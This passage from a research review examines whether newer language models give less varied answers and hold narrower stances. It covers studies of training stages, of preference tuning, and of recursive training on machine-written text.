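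Even with this increase, different models still give answers with similar content. In a group of 18 models that included the 15 open ones, the average sentence-by-sentence distance was 0.26 between two answers from the same model and 0.32 between answers from different models, only about a fifth more. For opening phrases, the distance was 0.07 within a model and 0.32 between models.

These results come mostly from small open models, because collecting dozens of answers per request from the largest commercial ones would have been expensive. Models from successive years also differ somewhat in size and design, so Qiu and colleagues describe the trends without attributing them to a cause.

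### Grammar and kinds of words

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), a study of news writing, suggests that older models also used a wider range of grammar and vocabulary than newer ones. Each model was given the headlines and first three words of *New York Times* articles and wrote the opening paragraphs. The older models were LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral base models from 2023, and the newer ones were GPT-4o and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and Mistral.

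The researchers analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English, which identifies grammatical constructions and sorts words into types by how they behave. One type might be verbs that need two complements, one of them a noun. They then calculated the entropy of the constructions and word types, which measures how varied they are. Both entropies hardly changed in the newspaper's own articles between 2023 and 2025. Both were lower for the newer models than for the older ones, especially for word types. The journalists used the widest range of constructions, but the older models used a wider range of word types than the journalists did.

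All the older models were base models and all the newer ones were post-trained, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from that of post-training. The task also differed, since the base models continued the text, while the newer ones were told to write one paragraph of several sentences as a professional journalist.

Some of the lost variety may have been inaccurate detail. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models left out specific names, dates and measurements, perhaps because this reduces factual errors. A model given only a headline has to guess such details, so an older model could score as more varied partly because it invented them. These measures also compare wording rather than opinions, and a writer can defend opposing policies in the same grammar or one policy in many styles.

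### Why the results disagree

The table sets out what each comparison of older and newer models found.

| Study | What it compared | Answers from one model | Answers from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Distinct claims | More varied, except in Qwen | Not measured |
| Wright and colleagues, reanalysis | Embeddings of the same texts | Little change for most models | Not measured |
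| Patel and colleagues | Embeddings | Not measured | More alike |
| Qiu and colleagues | 25 measures of content and form | More alike on 17 of 22 | More alike by embedding, less alike on 14 of 21 measures |
| Gude and colleagues | Grammar and word types | Less varied | Not measured |

Both Patel and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues found that embeddings of whole answers from different models moved closer together. Qiu and colleagues' other measures capture detail that the embeddings miss. The most likely reading is that models from different developers increasingly cover the same topics in reply to a request, while differing more in the particular points they make and in how they phrase them.

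The conflict over variety within one model is harder to resolve. Wright and colleagues found a rise in the variety of claims, but Qiu and colleagues found more repetition. Their models overlap only partly, but both groups tested successive versions of Gemma, so a difference in method is a more likely explanation than the choice of models. Wright and colleagues gave each model 200 different requests about a topic and took one answer to each, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same request at least 30 times.

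Suppose an older model answers every request about nuclear weapons with a general overview and varies the details at random. Its successor follows instructions more closely, giving a history or a list of risks when asked for one, but it writes nearly the same history every time. The successor would make a wider range of claims than the older model across 200 different requests, but its answers would vary less across 30 repetitions of one request. This explanation is untested. Testing it would require many answers to each of many requests, all from the same series of models.

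If it is right, newer models would give a wider range of information to users who phrase their questions differently, and more uniform answers to users who ask in the same words.

Wright and colleagues did not record which side of a moral or political question each claim supports, but they have published their data, including the claims about same-sex marriage, affirmative action and the other general topics. Other researchers could sort those claims by the position they favour, then compare how evenly older and newer models' claims are spread and how many positions disappear. That would show whether a model has learned more arguments on every side or only more facts.

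## Experiments on training stages and on training with model output

A new release usually differs from its predecessor in size, training text and training method, so comparing the two cannot show which difference made the answers more or less varied. Experiments can change one thing at a time. Some follow one open model through its training, using copies (checkpoints) that the developer saved after each stage. Others train a series of small models on one another's output to see what happens when machine-written text replaces part of the human text.

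### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh gave the census prompts to checkpoints of four open models, 20 times each. The table shows the average entropy of the answers in bits.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
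| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3.41 | – | – | 2.04 |

For OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning lowers the effective number of answers from about 9 to 2.5, and the two later stages lower it only to 2.1. Fine-tuning also causes the largest drop in the other two models with intermediate checkpoints. But the size of the drop varies greatly between post-training recipes, since Tülu 3 finishes with about 8 effective answers, almost as many as OLMo 3.1 32B had before any post-training.

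Part of the first drop in entropy comes from the model learning to answer the prompt. After "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", a base model may simply continue with another similar exercise. Parikh's scoring takes the last word of a reply, so it can count a stray word from that exercise as an answer. Fine-tuning removes these replies, which lowers entropy even if the model would still name the same trees. On the other hand, the table probably understates the base models' true entropy, because it uses only 20 answers per prompt.

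To separate preference from the ability to answer, Parikh compared the probabilities that the models gave to about six popular answers in each category, which requires no written reply. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the census's most common answer first in 68 per cent of categories. Fine-tuning did not raise that figure, but it increased that answer's share of the probability among the six from 44 to 58 per cent. If the other five answers split the rest equally, the effective number would fall from 4.9 to 3.9, a much smaller narrowing than from 9 to 2.5.

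Lake and colleagues have similar evidence on contested questions. They tested the base version of Llama 2, the chat version, and the base version with a prompt. The prompt contained instructions and three sample exchanges, to show the base model how an assistant replies without training it further. On their 434 controversial questions, two answers from the plain base model shared 17 per cent of their vocabulary, compared with 23 per cent for the prompted base model and 36 per cent for the chat model. So about a third of the increase in similarity appeared without any change to the model. On their 50 open-ended questions, more than half did. But the prompt conveyed more than a format, since it also included an instruction to be socially responsible and permission to decline some controversial topics.

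With stronger hints, including a summary of the chat model's reply, the base model could produce answers nearly as close to the chat model's as the chat model's answers were to one another. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it does not show that the chat model can still produce everything the base model could, including views that have disappeared from the chat model's answers.

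### Which stage removes the variety

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most, perhaps partly because the answer depends on the training data. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 that went through the same three stages with different data. The reasoning version, Think, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety at fine-tuning, and the effects of the later stages roughly cancelled out.

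The ordinary assistant, Instruct, started from that narrowed, fine-tuned model and was trained on a broader set of answers, including some by three GPT models. This restored about 40 per cent of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removed a further 23 per cent of the base model's variety, compared with 4 per cent for Think. In the end, Instruct kept 34 per cent of the original variety and Think kept 38 per cent. A researcher who studied only Think would blame fine-tuning and miss the large loss that preference tuning can also cause. The partial recovery also shows that a model trained further on broader data can become more varied than the one it started from.

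A third set of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93 per cent of the variety on average. These models wrote stories no better than the base model's, so the training had probably changed little outside the tasks it rewarded. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning preserves variety in general.

These percentages come from text embeddings, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a program that judges whether one answer contradicts another. On prompts about contested values, Think's answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, even though its embedding score fell by 78 per cent. This was not true of Instruct's answers. The researchers could not tell whether Think's answers expressed several viewpoints or were merely incoherent.

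### Stances through fine-tuning and preference tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and directly tracked their stances. At regular intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

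The researchers compared two popular training sets that contain replies written by models. WildChat is a set of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72 per cent of its examples on relevant topics were neutral. Alpaca is a synthetic set of tasks and answers, and 67 per cent of its relevant examples were supportive. Training the three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share had nearly peaked after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. A single round of training on another model's replies can therefore pass on that model's stance, even when the developer only wanted to teach the new model to follow instructions.

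Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference tuning, all of which learn from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply:

- PPO trains a separate model to score replies, rewards high scores and penalises moves away from the fine-tuned model.
- DPO makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones, measuring the change against the fine-tuned model.
- SimPO drops the comparison with the fine-tuned model and largely stops adjusting once the preferred reply is ahead by a set margin.

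Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of two standard preference datasets on stances as minimal, but that seems too strong for some of their own figures. On one of the datasets, preference tuning reduced the neutral share of answers on abortion, immigration and climate change under all three methods, by between 5 and 24 points. The largest drop exceeds the 15-point shift from Alpaca. In this experiment, neutrality came from the fine-tuning data, with no visible contribution from raters' supposed preference for caution.

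Standard preference data moves stances less than it could because the preferred and rejected replies usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. To test this, the researchers created 9,453 prompts, each with one reply in favour of a position and one against. When they trained the small Llama model to prefer the supportive reply, support on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, by 15 under SimPO and not at all under PPO. When they trained it to prefer the opposing reply, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO moved stances more when the researchers weakened its penalty. Two releases trained on identical preferences could therefore take different positions if the developer changed the training method or one setting.

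The study measures shares for a whole topic, so it does not show whether a model repeats itself on a particular question. Its neutral category also includes both evasive replies and replies that explain each side. Lake and colleagues put replies that presented both sides in a separate category, so they could show that some of the variety lost across answers had reappeared within longer single answers. The rise in neutral replies after training on WildChat might reflect more variety within answers or only a loss of variety. Bhatia and colleagues also capped replies at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so a reply that began with the case for immigration might count as support because the cap cut it off before the case against.

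### Twenty generations of political tweets

Training on WildChat passes on one model's habits once, but researchers have also repeated the process, training each model on the output of earlier ones. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) tested how this affects variety of language and, according to Parikh, found that variety fell in the first synthetic generation. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) extended the method to political lean in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*.

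Their experiments begin with a base model of between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, which they train on 8,000 human posts. The model then writes posts, which go into a pool with fresh human posts. The researchers train a new base model on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool, add its output to the pool, and repeat the process for 20 generations. Each generation adds 4,000 posts to the pool, and the researchers fix the machine-written share in advance.

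Models trained on a large collection of ordinary tweets lost almost no quality or variety in their output when one post in 16 was machine-written. The losses grew as the machine-written share rose to an eighth and then a quarter, and levelled off at about half. The share mattered less with other collections, including one of tweets by US senators, where the output lost little variety overall.

The political experiment used those senators' tweets, all from 2021. Kovač and colleagues made five training sets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had Llama 3.3 70B rate the models' tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and both extremes became rarer, while the shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. Non-political tweets increased only slightly, so the shift was not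 just a move away from political topics.

The average lean changed less consistently. When the human tweets leaned strongly either way, it moved towards the centre. When they leaned moderately left, the output was further left, and when they leaned moderately right, the output crossed to the left. The leftward shift was stronger when the researchers excluded neutral tweets. They suggest that the output tended both towards neutrality and towards the left. Measuring only the average would have missed the loss of both extremes.

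Neutral content grew here although no stage of training rewarded caution or balance. A more neutral release may therefore not reflect a developer's effort to be even-handed. However, the models wrote under a sampling rule that drops any word much less likely than the most likely one, which removes some unusual wordings in every generation. The paper also does not state the share of human-written text in the political runs and shows the drift in charts, so the rate of drift cannot be established from it, only the direction.

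### Several models instead of one

In these chains, one model wrote all the synthetic text in each generation. The web contains the output of many models, which might correct one another's errors. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this by dividing a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it equally among the copies for the next round. The main experiment ran for ten rounds with no new human text.

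They scored the models by perplexity on human-written text, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprise at each token, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A single model had the best average score over the first two or three rounds, and a group of four had the best average over all ten. With a larger version of one model family, the best group size over ten rounds was 16. The single model got worse quickly, while the group of 16 started badly because each member had little text to learn from, and then improved.

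Replacing 10 per cent of the machine-written text with human text in each round slowed the deterioration, especially for the single model, but barely changed the number of models that worked best.

Dividing the text also means that each model trains on less, and when the text is poor, less training does less harm. Hodel and West accept that this contributes to the result, but report further checks in which the amount of text could not fully explain it. More importantly, perplexity does not measure opinion. A model that had lost a minority view would have higher perplexity on text that expresses it, but perplexity also rises when a model loses facts or grammar.

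A mixture of models can restore a view only if at least one of them still produces it. The copies in this experiment differed because they were trained on different passages. Commercial models differ in more ways, but in the census they mostly favoured the same answers, so pooling several of them would do little to preserve an answer that they all avoid.

### From these experiments to commercial releases

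Twenty generations is far more than any text on the web has been through. If new models learned from the web once a year, the output of an early 2023 chatbot would have passed through only three or four generations by now. The share of machine-written text in the experiments is also hard to compare with the share in real training data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of webpages contain AI text, which is close to the quarter at which the tweet experiments showed clear losses. But a training corpus also includes older text, which lowers the share. If half the corpus predates chatbots and 24 per cent of the rest is machine-written, the overall share is 12 per cent, about the level at which the losses were smaller. Developers also filter what they collect, and people discard much of what chatbots write for them, whereas Kovač and colleagues' models learned from unselected output.

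Different parts of the web may also narrow at different speeds. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, the properties of one source rarely affected what the models wrote in the style of another. Only three of the 21 statistically significant relationships were between different sources. A narrowing of political argument on social media might therefore not affect a model's encyclopaedic writing, and an average over the whole web would be a poor measure of either.

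Recycled text is more likely to affect the next release through deliberate fine-tuning on model output than through the web. Think's fine-tuning data came from two other models, so nearly all of it was machine-written, and *Value Drifts* shows that one round of fine-tuning can be enough to shift a model's stances. But training on model output does not by itself determine how varied a model's answers are. DeepSeek trained the March 2025 version of V3 on the output of its reasoning model R1, and in the census this version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2 was also trained, directly or through earlier versions, on model-written reasoning, but it gave the same answer all eight times in only seven categories.

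### What would show that recycled text was the cause

A developer could test the effect of the machine-written text by training the new release twice from the same base model with the same recipe, once with that text and once with human text on the same subjects. Repeating each version several times would show how much identical runs differ by chance. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) includes a similar human-only comparison in a study of gender bias in biographies. It also distinguishes training a fresh base model in every round from continuing to train the same one, which could give different results.

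To test opinions, the experiment also needs a model trained on human text with the same mix of stances as the machine-written text. If 72 per cent of the machine-written replies are neutral, as in WildChat, then 72 per cent of the human replies should be too. If the human replies narrow the model's range of opinion just as much, the cause is the one-sidedness of the examples rather than who wrote them. If only the machine-written replies narrow it, and the effect grows with their share of the training data, there is a strong case that recycled text is the cause.

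A less expensive approach is to trace a distinctive habit to the data. In 199 attempts at "Pick a word", the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity", the most common answer in the census. The rate rose to 14 per cent after fine-tuning and fell to 2 per cent by the end of training. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those examples include a simulated random-word tool, written by a model, that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. He treats this as a correlation and proposes training a model with and without the examples that contain the word.

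The equivalent for opinions would be a release that adopts its source model's odd positions on minor questions, where most models don't share those positions, and loses them when the developer removes the relevant examples and retrains. Outsiders don't have the training data or intermediate checkpoints of commercial models, so they can only look for the resemblance. Two models could also acquire the same odd position from the same human text.
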